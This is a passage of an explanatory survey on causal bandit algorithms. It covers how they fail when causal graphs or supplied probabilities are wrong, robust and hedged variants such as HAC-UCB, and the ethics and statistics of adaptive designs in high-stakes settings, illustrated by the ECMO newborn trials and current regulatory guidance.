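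The learner's estimate for sprinklers is exactly right. Its harvests match its predictions every season because its only error is about the action it no longer takes.

Choosing sprinklers loses 1/24 of a good harvest per season, or about 41,700 good harvests over a million seasons. The standard analysis of UCB limits its regret on the same problem to roughly 1,330. The theorem's lower bound on the loss from choosing sprinklers is smaller, T/120 for large T, because the proof counts only some of the seasons.

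UCB avoids the trap because it gives mulch its own bonus, which eventually makes the learner try mulch again. C-UCB gives bonuses to wet and dry soil instead. Every season with sprinklers shrinks both bonuses, so the learner becomes more confident about mulch without using it.

The same thing can happen to any method that discards actions by assumption, without data on them. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof needs only small changes to cover C-UCB-2, the variant whose regret stays below a constant when its assumptions hold, and the causal version of Thompson sampling. They expect the parallel bandit algorithm to have a similar weakness, but this would need a separate proof. A learner that prunes its actions with POMISs takes the same risk when its graph omits a hidden common cause.

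### Using the shortcut while testing it

Bilodeau and colleagues propose HAC-UCB, an algorithm that uses the causal shortcut as long as it agrees with direct evidence. Let K be the number of actions and Z the number of values of the observed variable.

1. Try each action about 4√T/K times, and record how often each value of the observed variable follows. If the figures supplied in advance are too far from these results, replace them.
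2. Try each action about √T/K more times, so that every action has some direct data.
3. In each later round, calculate two scores for every action: UCB's, from that action's own rewards, and C-UCB's, from the pooled rewards.
4. If the two scores agree within a margin of error for every action, take the action that C-UCB recommends.
5. If they disagree for any action, switch to UCB and never switch back.

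The first two steps take about 5√T rounds, or 5,000 out of a million. They are essential because a learner that never tried mulch would have no direct score to compare with the causal one.

If the shortcut is valid and the supplied figures are accurate enough, regret is of order √(ZT) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for C-UCB. If the shortcut is invalid, regret is at most of order T^(3/4). The margin of error shrinks like T^(−1/4), so an error just small enough to go undetected by the test can reduce reward by about that much in each of T rounds, for a total of order T^(3/4).

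This bound is better than regret proportional to T, but its constants are large. With two actions and two values, it falls below T only after about 100 billion rounds.

The algorithm did much better than this in simulations with 20 actions, two values of the observed variable and 300 runs. When the shortcut was valid, HAC-UCB and C-UCB had almost identical regret, far below UCB's. C-UCB-2 did worse than UCB because the best action almost always produced the same value of the observed variable, which left the learner with hardly any data on the other value. When the shortcut was invalid, regret grew in proportion to T for C-UCB and C-UCB-2. HAC-UCB switched to UCB, so its regret grew more slowly, but it still did worse than UCB used from the start.

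It is unclear why the algorithm switched in the second result. The published margin includes an allowance of √(KZ log T)/T^(1/4) for errors in the supplied figures. With 5,000 rounds, this allowance is about 2.2, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the test, taken literally, could not have failed in these simulations.

### Why no algorithm gets both benefits

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match both C-UCB when the shortcut is valid and UCB when it is not. Any algorithm whose regret is at most of order √(KT) on every problem must have regret of order √(KT) on some problem where the shortcut is valid.

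The proof compares two problems. In the first, the shortcut is valid. One action succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ, and all the others succeed with probability 1/2. In the second, one of those other actions also affects the reward directly, which raises its success probability to 1/2 + 2Δ. The observed variable behaves identically in both problems, so the learner can tell them apart only by trying that action.

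To be safe, a learner must rule this out for every action. Each check takes about 1/Δ² rounds and loses Δ per round, so checking all K actions loses about K/Δ. If Δ is about √(K/T), the total loss is of order √(KT), and the learner has done the exploration that the causal shortcut should have saved.

In *Causal Bandits: The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity* (2024), Liu, Attias and Roy work out the trade-off between the two benefits. Let R₁ be the learner's worst regret when the shortcut is valid and R₂ its worst regret on any problem. Unless R₂ is proportional to T, the product R₁·R₂ must be at least of order KT. A learner can achieve any pair that meets this condition, up to logarithmic factors, provided R₁ is at least √(ZT) and R₂ is at least √(KT).

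For 100 actions, four values and a million rounds, the main options are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Approach | Regret if the shortcut is valid | Worst regret if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| UCB alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Partial use of the shortcut | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Full use, with the best possible protection | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| HAC-UCB | 2,000 | 632,000 |
| C-UCB alone | 2,000 | Proportional to T |

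Using the shortcut fully gains 8,000 compared with UCB if the assumption is true and loses 40,000 if it is false. Based on these worst cases, the shortcut is worthwhile only if the learner assigns the assumption a probability above five-sixths.

A method called dynamic balancing achieves these trade-offs. It assigns C-UCB and UCB each a stated limit on regret and, in each round, follows the one whose limit so far is lower after some scaling. If one algorithm's rewards fall too far below the other's for its stated limit to be true, dynamic balancing stops using it, but can bring it back later. HAC-UCB, by contrast, follows C-UCB in every round until the test fails, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this long initial period may account for most of its regret.

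### Errors in the supplied figures

A correct graph isn't enough if the learner's estimates of how actions affect the observed variable are wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that without any such estimates, no algorithm can guarantee regret better than order √(KT), even when the shortcut is valid.

Approximate probabilities can be enough, but they have to be very accurate. Let ε be the largest total error in the probabilities for any one action. Bilodeau and colleagues show that C-UCB keeps its optimal rate if ε is about √(Z/T), which is 0.002 in the example with 100 actions. According to Liu and colleagues, an ε of order √(K/T), or about 0.01 here, can eliminate C-UCB's advantage over UCB.

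The learner cannot reach this accuracy by experiment, because estimating four probabilities to within a total error of 0.002 takes on the order of a million trials per action, and the learner has only a million rounds in all. The probabilities have to come from another source, as they did for the company that could count the emails in its own pool.

A learner might also try to find the right variables from its data instead of assuming them. *Causal Bandits without Prior Knowledge Using Separating Sets* (De Kroon, Belgrave and Mooij, 2020) proposes doing this by combining a bandit algorithm with causal discovery. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the resulting estimates were biased in the experiments, so the method is not guaranteed to converge on the best action.

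### Models that drift

An assumption can also be true in most rounds and false in a few. *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models* (Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) studies linear models with soft interventions in which the strength of the arrows sometimes differs from normal. For example, a sensor might fail for a day, or someone might tamper with the data. The learner knows the graph, which doesn't change.

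They argue that very few rounds with deviations are enough to undo earlier guarantees. With 100,000 rounds and a longest causal path of three arrows, more than six such rounds are too many. They say existing algorithms then have regret proportional to T, the number of rounds, but they show only that an upper bound on the regret becomes that large. The algorithms might do better in practice.

Their own algorithm, Robust-LCB, estimates the arrows by regression but gives less weight to rounds in which a variable's parents have unusual values, because those rounds have the most influence on the regression line. The weights do not depend on whether the outcome looks wrong, so the algorithm can limit the damage from any one round without working out which rounds to distrust.

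Let C measure the total size of the deviations over all rounds, for the variable with the most. A follow-up, *Improved Bound for Robust Causal Bandits with Linear Models* (Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), shows that regret is at most of order

d^(L−1/2)·(√T + C),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the largest number of parents of any variable and L the length of the longest path. The first paper's bound also grew with the number of variables. With 100,000 rounds, C can be as high as about 316 before it dominates √T.

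Some dependence on C is unavoidable. If the reward is pure noise for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess in those rounds, and on some problems at least half of its guesses will be wrong.

The learner must also know C, or an upper bound on it, in advance, and a cautious bound weakens the guarantee. If the arrows change permanently halfway through, C is proportional to T and the guarantee is useless. Robust-LCB therefore protects against occasional faults but not against a graph that is wrong throughout.

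### Wrong graphs in causal Bayesian optimisation

Causal Bayesian optimisation also relies on its graph to turn passive records into a first guess of each intervention's effect. In their survey of these methods, Huang and colleagues distinguish two situations. If a correct graph shows that the records do not determine an effect, a sound method starts with a wide range of possible values. If the graph is wrong, the method may start with a narrow range around the wrong value. The farmer is in the first situation if her graph includes the hidden clouds, and in the second if it leaves them out.

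In the benchmark's stress tests, the learner gets a graph with an arrow added, deleted or reversed, or one that leaves out a hidden common cause, while the real system stays the same. These errors can change how the methods rank, so the method that does best with the correct graph may not be the best choice for someone who doubts their own graph.

In the main tests, where the graph was correct, how much using the graph helped depended heavily on the problem. The table shows GAP scores (higher is better) after 100 trials, averaged over 20 runs.

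| Problem | Ordinary optimiser | Best causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reef | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Rosenbrock function | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Alpine2 function | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Four-variable problem (Chain-hard) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Healthcare | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Three-variable chain (ToyGraph) | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column overstates how well a causal method chosen in advance would do, because it takes the best of seven on each problem (the best of two for Rosenbrock and Alpine2), and the best method differs between problems. On the four-variable problem, the ordinary optimiser was well ahead when fewer trials were allowed, scoring 0.92 against 0.71 after 50 trials.

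Rosenbrock and Alpine2 are standard test functions whose inputs do not affect one another, so a causal method has no such effects to exploit. A learner with a doubtful causal graph loses little by ignoring it on problems like these, but would lose a great deal on the healthcare problem. Across the eight problems with hard interventions, no two methods differed significantly in average rank.

### What a learner can detect

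Some false assumptions show up without extra effort. The farmer who overlooks the clouds expects rain covers to produce a good harvest in 56% of seasons, but they do so in only 40%. After 100 seasons with the covers, the gap is more than three standard errors, so she can notice the problem by comparing her predictions with her results, if she is willing to doubt the graph.

Other errors stay hidden until the learner does something that is pointless according to its model. In the exclusive-or example, a learner that overlooks the hidden cause always sets X2 and earns 0.5 a round, as it expects. If it stopped intervening for ten rounds, it would see the reward equal X1 every time. Its graph implies that the reward is independent of X1 given X2, so ten matches in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand.

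Observation alone can't always show that a causal model is wrong, so the farmer who prefers sprinklers has to try mulch to test hers. Her model predicts that mulch has a success rate of 0.583, but the true rate is 0.667, and she needs about 290 trials for the gap to reach three standard errors. If her model is right, each trial loses her an average of 1/24 of a good harvest. If it is wrong, she gains 1/24 on average in each of those seasons and in every later one. With a 5% chance that the model is wrong, the test is worthwhile if she expects to farm for more than about 5,500 seasons. No farmer will have that many seasons, though a website might have that many rounds in an hour.

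A failed test also doesn't show which assumption is false. Mulch might affect the crop directly, or a hidden cause might affect both moisture and yield. HAC-UCB can switch to UCB without identifying the false assumption, because UCB relies on neither. A learner that repairs its graph has to identify it, which may take further experiments.

Passing a test is weak evidence that the causal assumptions are right, because it rules out only errors large enough to detect with the actions the learner has tried. Two causal graphs may also predict the same results for every action now available. Choosing the wrong one does no harm until conditions change, but the learner cannot detect the mistake from its own data before then.

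## High-stakes settings: when an experiment can do lasting harm

The farmer who tests her causal model by trying mulch risks part of a harvest, and she can go back to sprinklers the next season. But if a doctor tries the wrong treatment, the patient may die. A bandit algorithm records both outcomes as rounds with a low reward, which leaves out the fact that a death can't be reversed.

### What regret guarantees take for granted

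A guarantee of low regret usually depends on four premises, which suit websites better than hospitals, governments or power grids.

| Premise | Why the guarantee needs it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are bounded | One bad round can add only a fixed amount to the regret | A failed test on a power grid causes more damage than years of better settings could repay |
| Rounds are repeatable | What the learner found earlier still applies | A government reforms pensions once in a generation, and the economy has changed since the last reform |
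| Outcomes are prompt | The learner can use each result in its next choice | A cancer drug takes years to show whether it extends life, and doctors treat hundreds more patients in the meantime |
| Mistakes are recoverable | The learner can return to where it was and do better | A patient loses a kidney |

Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory about sequential decisions assumes that a learner can recover from any error. Bandit theory builds in this assumption by limiting the size of rewards. Theory for problems with many steps assumes that the environment resets or that the learner can always return to any earlier state. Under these assumptions, the learner can safely try everything because later rounds make up for early losses.

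Regret also doesn't reflect how losses are distributed across rounds. A learner that loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds has the same regret as one that loses 100 in a single round and nothing in the others. If the loss of 100 is a death, few people would consider the two learners equally good.

Rare disasters are also hard to learn about. Suppose an action has a 99.9% chance of earning 1 and a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000. Its mean reward is about −1, but a learner that tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only rewards of 1.

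### Twelve newborns and an urn

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a simplified heart-lung machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body, so damaged lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, surgeons at the University of Michigan and two other centres had used it on 55 dying newborns. Of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg, 28 survived. The Michigan team felt obliged to run a randomised trial, but did not want to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the infants.

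Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their solution, a rule called randomised play-the-winner.

1. Put one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment in an urn.
2. For each new infant, draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other one.
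4. Once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind, stop randomising and use the better treatment.

The trial admitted only infants whom doctors judged to have at least an 80% chance of dying. The first infant was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional treatment and died. These two results raised the odds of drawing ECMO to three to one. The next eight infants were all assigned to ECMO and survived, which ended the randomised phase. Two more infants then received ECMO and also survived.

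Equal allocation would have put six of the 12 infants on conventional treatment instead of one. If 80% of infants die on conventional treatment and none die on ECMO, the urn's allocation saved about four lives.

The problem suited a bandit algorithm unusually well because doctors knew within days whether a treatment had worked. But the trial counted infants as survivors once they left hospital, so this quick outcome missed the later deaths of three of the 11 ECMO survivors. One of the three had suffered a brain haemorrhage while on ECMO and died at 18 months.

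The trial also had an unusual consent procedure. The doctors asked parents for consent only after the draw assigned their infant to ECMO, because they believed conventional treatment needed no special permission. This spared frightened parents a confusing choice, but the doctors also withheld information about the study from the parents of an infant on conventional treatment.

### What the trial failed to prove

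Only one infant in the trial received conventional treatment, so the trial provided almost no evidence about how such infants fare without ECMO. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, cites commentators who said that this infant was also the most severely ill in the study.

Even the strength of the evidence is unclear. Suppose ECMO made no difference, so that the same 11 infants would have survived on either treatment. The question is then how likely the urn was to assign all 11 to ECMO by chance, which could happen in two ways.

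| Treatment of the infant who died | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1/2 × 1/3 × (3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13) | 3.8% |
| ECMO | 1/2 × 2/3 × (2/4 × 3/5 × … × 11/13) | 1.3% |

The total is 5.1%, which matches the exact p-value of 0.051 that Ware reports from another statistician's analysis. The calculation treats all 12 infants as randomised, although the last two were not. Counting only the perfect split in the first row would give 3.8%.

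Ware and a colleague had earlier raised a different objection. The trial's rule chose whichever treatment did better, so it would have chosen ECMO half the time if the two were equally good. Bartlett and colleagues put the probability that ECMO was better at 1.0, assuming that 90% of such infants die on conventional treatment. That assumption came from past experience, and the trial could not test it.

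The shortage of comparison data was foreseeable. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does, the urn has a 36% chance of assigning at most one of the first ten infants to conventional treatment. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have lowered this chance to 13%, but the expected number of infants on conventional treatment would have risen from 2.0 to 3.1, which means about one more death.

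### What followed

Ware and his medical colleagues at two Boston hospitals did not think the Michigan results justified routine use of ECMO, so they ran another trial from 1986 to 1988. They randomised infants in equal numbers until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later infants the other treatment. The fourth death on conventional treatment came after 19 infants had been randomised.

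By then, a standard test gave a p-value of 0.054. Using a prior that ignored all earlier experience, Ware also calculated a 1% probability that ECMO was the worse treatment, and found further randomisation difficult to defend. The statistician Donald Berry argued in a comment published with Ware's paper that the trial should never have randomised anyone, because the Michigan results and older records were already convincing.

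However, the older records had been too pessimistic about conventional treatment in Boston. Of 13 similar infants treated there in 1982 and 1983, 11 had died, but six of the ten given it in the trial survived. Berry noted that the Michigan infants were generally sicker, so the higher death rate might still have applied to them.

British doctors remained unconvinced and ran a larger trial with equal allocation throughout. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports that the trial stopped recruiting early because ECMO had a clear advantage.

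| Trial | Allocation | Deaths on conventional treatment | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Urn | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston | Equal until the fourth death, then ECMO only | 4 of 10 | 1 of 29 |
| UK | Equal | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

About 24 more of the 92 British infants in the conventional group would have lived if their death rate had matched the ECMO group's. Fixed randomisation therefore also does lasting harm, and a trial's ethics committee has to weigh that harm against that of an adaptive design.

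But the British trial settled the question that the Michigan trial had left open. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two American trials had held back the spread of ECMO. In a follow-up, Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) found that the survival benefit lasted to age four and that the children had favourable outcomes.

The Michigan design kept cumulative regret low for the 12 infants in the trial. Infants elsewhere depended on the trial's recommendation, so what mattered for them was simple regret and whether other doctors would believe the result. Assigning a few more infants to conventional treatment might have saved many others later, although doubts about cost and long-term effects would probably have remained.

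### The debate about adaptive randomisation

In what statisticians call response-adaptive randomisation, the chance of getting each treatment depends on earlier patients' results. Thompson sampling is one example. After the ECMO controversy, hardly anyone used such designs in medicine for 20 years. Since then, they have been used in the cancer trials BATTLE and I-SPY 2, and in REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that expanded to include COVID-19.

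Response-adaptive randomisation remains controversial. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) quote one critic who advises "Just Say No". They think many objections apply to particular rules, not to the method in general.

A learner that adapts its allocation may favour the worse treatment by mistake. Robertson and colleagues simulated a trial with 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson sampling had a 14% chance of giving the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one, compared with 7% for coin flips and at most 1% for randomised play-the-winner. But Thompson sampling also produced close to the highest possible number of successes. Restricting how far the allocation can shift limits both the risk and the benefit.

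Another objection is that adaptive designs have less statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. This is often true of Thompson sampling, but equal allocation does not always maximise power either. For success rates p₀ and p₁, the most powerful design gives the second treatment a share of

√(p₁(1 − p₁)) / (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))).

With success rates of 60% and 90%, the most powerful trial gives only 38% of patients the better treatment. A rule that minimises failures for a given power raises this to 55%, which is only slightly better for patients than the 50% under equal allocation.

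The most serious objection concerns changes over time. Suppose two equally good treatments both succeed in 40% of the first 100 patients and 60% of the next 100, because general care has improved. Treatment B happens to start well, so the learner raises its share of patients from half to four-fifths.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Next 100 patients | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
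| Total | 46% | 52% |

Treatment B looks better only because more of its patients came later. Even though the learner randomised every patient, the date is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, as cloud cover was for moisture and yield. The same correction works here. Comparing the treatments within each period removes the apparent difference but requires a larger trial.

Robertson and colleagues describe simulated trials of 100 patients in which the treatments did not differ, but the success rate rose by 24 percentage points from the first ten patients to the last ten. With an assignment rule designed to benefit patients as much as possible, almost 25% of trials showed a false difference, instead of the intended 5%. With a rule designed to preserve statistical power, the figure was just above 5%. Smaller changes over time led to fewer false differences.

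### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept adaptive trials but want the rules fixed in advance. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline called E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*. The draft defines an adaptive design as one with changes planned in advance and based on accumulating data, as Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft also covers control of false positives, appropriate estimates of treatment effects, trial integrity and Bayesian designs.

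Under the draft ICH E20 guideline, companies should justify choosing an adaptive design. In *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that drug companies and industry groups objected because this seemed to require more work than a conventional trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues the ICH guidelines it adopts as guidance to industry. Its own 2019 guidance on adaptive designs already discusses using simulations to plan such trials and estimate their error rates.

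A causal bandit could in principle meet these requirements, since investigators can specify its algorithm for choosing actions before the trial. A learner that revises its causal graph during the trial would be harder to approve, because the plan would have to specify how the graph may change and the simulations would have to include cases where the graph is wrong.

### Why adaptive data bias ordinary estimates

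Even if nothing changes over time, a treatment's average result can be misleading if earlier results affected who received it. Suppose a new drug works for half of all patients. The first patient gets it. If it works, the second patient gets it with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2.

| First patient | Second patient gets the drug | Probability | Ordinary estimate, on average | Weighted estimate, on average |
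|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Success | No | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure | Yes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Failure | No | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | | | 0.425 | 0.50 |

The ordinary estimate is the share of treated patients for whom the drug worked. It is too low on average because an unlucky start makes the learner stop collecting data, so nothing corrects the bad impression. After a lucky start, more data usually bring the estimate back down. In general, if N is the number of patients who get a treatment and p̂ its observed success rate, the bias in a trial that does not stop early is

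−Cov(N, p̂) / E(N),

which is −0.075 here. Robertson and colleagues note that the bias shrinks as more patients receive the treatment, and that it tends to be small for randomised play-the-winner. The bias in the estimated difference between two treatments can go either way.

The last column shows a correction called inverse probability weighting. It divides each result by the probability that the patient would get the drug, then averages over both patients. A success in the second patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 after a good start and 1/0.2 = 5 after a bad one. The estimate is now right on average but much less stable. If the drug fails in the first patient and works in the second, the estimated success rate is 250%.

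A re-randomisation test avoids estimating the success rate. It keeps the results fixed and reruns the allocation rule many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference, as in the calculation for the 12 newborns. The test also protects against unknown changes over time, but it can miss real differences that a standard test would find.

In large trials, standard tests are often valid without any correction, provided that each treatment's share of patients settles strictly between 0 and 1. UCB and Thompson sampling don't meet this condition when one treatment is best, because the shares of the others shrink towards zero. The learner can meet it by assigning every treatment with at least some minimum probability, but then its regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. For example, with two treatments whose success rates differ by 0.1 and a minimum probability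 of 10%, a trial of 10,000 patients has about 100 fewer successes than if everyone had received the better treatment.

### A safe baseline

Corrections of this kind guard against wrong conclusions, but they don't protect the patients. One way to protect patients is to require that the learner never do much worse than the usual treatment. Suppose the usual treatment succeeds 60% of the time, and the learner's total expected successes must never fall more than 10% below what the usual treatment would achieve over the same number of rounds. Even if an experimental treatment never works, the learner can try it once after nine rounds of usual treatment, because 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 is exactly 90% of the 6 successes expected from ten rounds.

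With a tolerance of 1%, the learner has to wait 99 rounds before it can experiment. If an experiment could instead lose the equivalent of 100 successes, a learner with the 10% tolerance would have to wait almost 1,700 rounds. If the loss has no limit, the learner can never experiment. Liaw and Plaut similarly note that existing methods with a safe fallback generally need a limit on the harm in one round and a baseline that satisfies the safety requirement by a known margin. These methods' regret guarantees get weaker as that margin shrinks.

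### Limits on harm

A learner can also measure harm separately from reward and keep it below a limit. Most such methods limit the expected harm, and Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue that this is not enough when larger doses also have less predictable effects. Their learner chooses a dose a between 0 and 1 for each patient. In the simplest case, where effects are proportional to the dose, it must satisfy

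a·(μ + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where μ is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, κ measures the noise, τ is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it.

Let μ be 0.5, κ 0.2 and τ 0.6. A limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose, but with normal noise 31% of such patients would exceed the limit. Capping each patient's chance of exceeding it at 1% lowers the dose to 54% of the full dose. Capping the chance that any of 1,000 such patients exceeds it at 1% lowers the dose to 41%. The benefit falls in proportion to the dose.

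These figures assume the learner knows μ. Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm has to estimate μ, so it uses a cautious estimate of toxicity and an optimistic estimate of benefit. With d patient features, its regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. This regret is measured against the best dose that satisfies the limit, so it does not include benefit lost because of the limit.

An intervention may improve the target while harming another variable. Aglietti and colleagues introduced constrained causal Bayesian optimisation in 2023 to handle this problem. The method uses a known causal graph and the data so far to predict both effects, and favours interventions that are likely to improve the target while keeping the other variables within set limits. The usual score for an intervention is its expected improvement multiplied by the probability that it respects those limits.

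| Intervention | Expected improvement | Chance of respecting the limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.09 | 95% | 0.086 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 50% | 0.075 |
| Drastic | 0.40 | 25% | 0.100 |

This score discourages harmful interventions without ruling them out, so the learner would try the drastic one. The probabilities also depend on the graph, so if it omits the arrow from a drug to the kidneys, the learner will be confident that the drug cannot harm them.

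The guarantee for the constrained algorithm in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (November 24, 2026) applies only to averages. One of the paper's examples has two desirable outcomes, the first of which must occur at least 25% of the time.

| Policy | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Set X to 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Do nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Flip a coin between the two settings | 25% | 50% |

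The coin flip meets the requirement and does better than any single action that meets it. But if the first outcome is freedom from serious side effects, half the patients get a treatment that gives everyone serious side effects. The algorithm guarantees that total violations of the requirement grow more slowly than the number of rounds. This may be acceptable for an advertising budget, but it allows early violations that harm patients, and good results for later patients cannot undo that harm.

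### Abstaining and asking for help

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can decline to act. In each round it receives a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in familiar situations. The setup also gives the learner a bound L on how much the policy's reward can change per unit of distance between two situations.

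They prove that caution is necessary. The reward for acting at distance x from the most familiar situation might be 1 − Lx. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms start this way, by trying every action once.

They also prove that caution cannot always keep regret low. Suppose every situation is at distance T, the number of rounds, and acting earns either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. With L = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, a learner that never acts may give up a total of 1,000, while one that acts once may lose 499. In both cases, worst-case regret is proportional to T.

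Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where its data have not already shown that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer horizons. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round falls towards zero. However, the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it gives little assurance for a patient with a long medical record. The algorithm also requires abstaining to be safe, which it would not have been for a newborn who could not breathe.

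The learner could instead ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut cite several methods that achieve good regret guarantees this way with a limited number of questions, even when mistakes are irreversible. But a mentor has to be available and know the answer. In 1985, doctors disagreed about ECMO, so there was no reliable mentor to ask.

Every method needs some assumption of this kind. If one action brings unlimited benefit and another does unlimited harm, a learner with no information about which is which can only guess.

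### Safe actions that leave the graph unknown

The safe actions may not include the ones that would reveal the causal graph. The soil scientist had three possible graphs for acidity, microbes and nitrogen. Suppose safety rules forbid her to change the acidity or sterilise the soil, so she can change only the nitrogen.

| True graph | What responds when she changes the nitrogen |
|---|---|
| Acidity → microbes → nitrogen | Nothing |
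| Acidity ← microbes ← nitrogen | Microbes and acidity |
| Acidity ← microbes → nitrogen | Nothing |

If nothing responds, further changes to the nitrogen cannot distinguish the first graph from the third. Changing the acidity could, because it would affect the microbes and the nitrogen under the first graph but neither under the third. But the rules forbid her from changing the acidity until she knows that doing so is safe, and she cannot learn that without changing it.

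An experimenter might be allowed to change soil acidity very slightly at first and make larger changes as she learns more. But if the effect is proportional to the change and the noise stays the same, detecting the effect of a change one tenth as large takes about 100 times as much data. If the microbes respond only to very acidic soil, small changes will never reveal the effect. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the noise shrinks along with the dose, so every dose above zero is equally informative. Many real systems will not have this property.

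Causal methods also have an advantage here because they can provide information without an experiment, which matters more when an experiment could do people more harm. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a learner that abstains finds out nothing about what would have happened if it had acted, but a learner with a causal graph can learn from naturally occurring values without intervening, if no hidden common cause distorts the comparison. Even with hidden causes, Zhang and Bareinboim's bounds can sometimes use old records to rule out a treatment without anyone trying it again.

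### Have causal bandits been used on people?

There seems to be no published case of a causal bandit choosing treatments for real patients or setting public policy. Adaptive randomisation trials such as I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP show that hospitals can run a bandit-like algorithm, but their allocation rules did not use a causal graph to share data between interventions. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated their lung cancer patients, and Lu and colleagues simulated their email campaigns. Huang and colleagues still list robustness to false causal assumptions among the problems to solve before causal Bayesian optimisation can work reliably outside controlled benchmarks.

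Reinforcement learning in general is more widely used. Rawat surveys deployments in recommendations, marketplaces, operations and physical systems. In many of these, the company gets quick feedback and can reverse a bad decision.

In *Leveraging Structural Priors and Historical Data for Practical Treatment Personalization*, Mwai (2025) writes that testing bandits on patients is rarely feasible because of ethical risks, safety concerns and regulation. A patient with rheumatoid arthritis may have dozens of possible treatments but can try only a few, so an algorithm that needs hundreds of rounds cannot help them. Mwai instead tests bandits on ADCB, a simulator that combines real data on Alzheimer's disease with expert knowledge of its causes and treatments.

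A simulator can show that an algorithm is too slow or takes too many risks without hurting anyone. It is less useful for testing the causal assumptions. If the experts who design the simulator also supply the learner's graph, both will contain the same mistakes, and the learner will do well in the simulator. Those mistakes could then make its regret grow with every real patient it treats.

A first trial on people could limit this risk by using the graph only to decide which treatments to include and how to divide patients among them. If the trial randomised every patient, kept a minimum share for each treatment and compared results using only the known allocation probabilities, a wrong graph would not invalidate the comparison or make a bad treatment look good. The trial would lose the large savings from pooling data through the graph, and it could still miss a good treatment that the graph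 had excluded.
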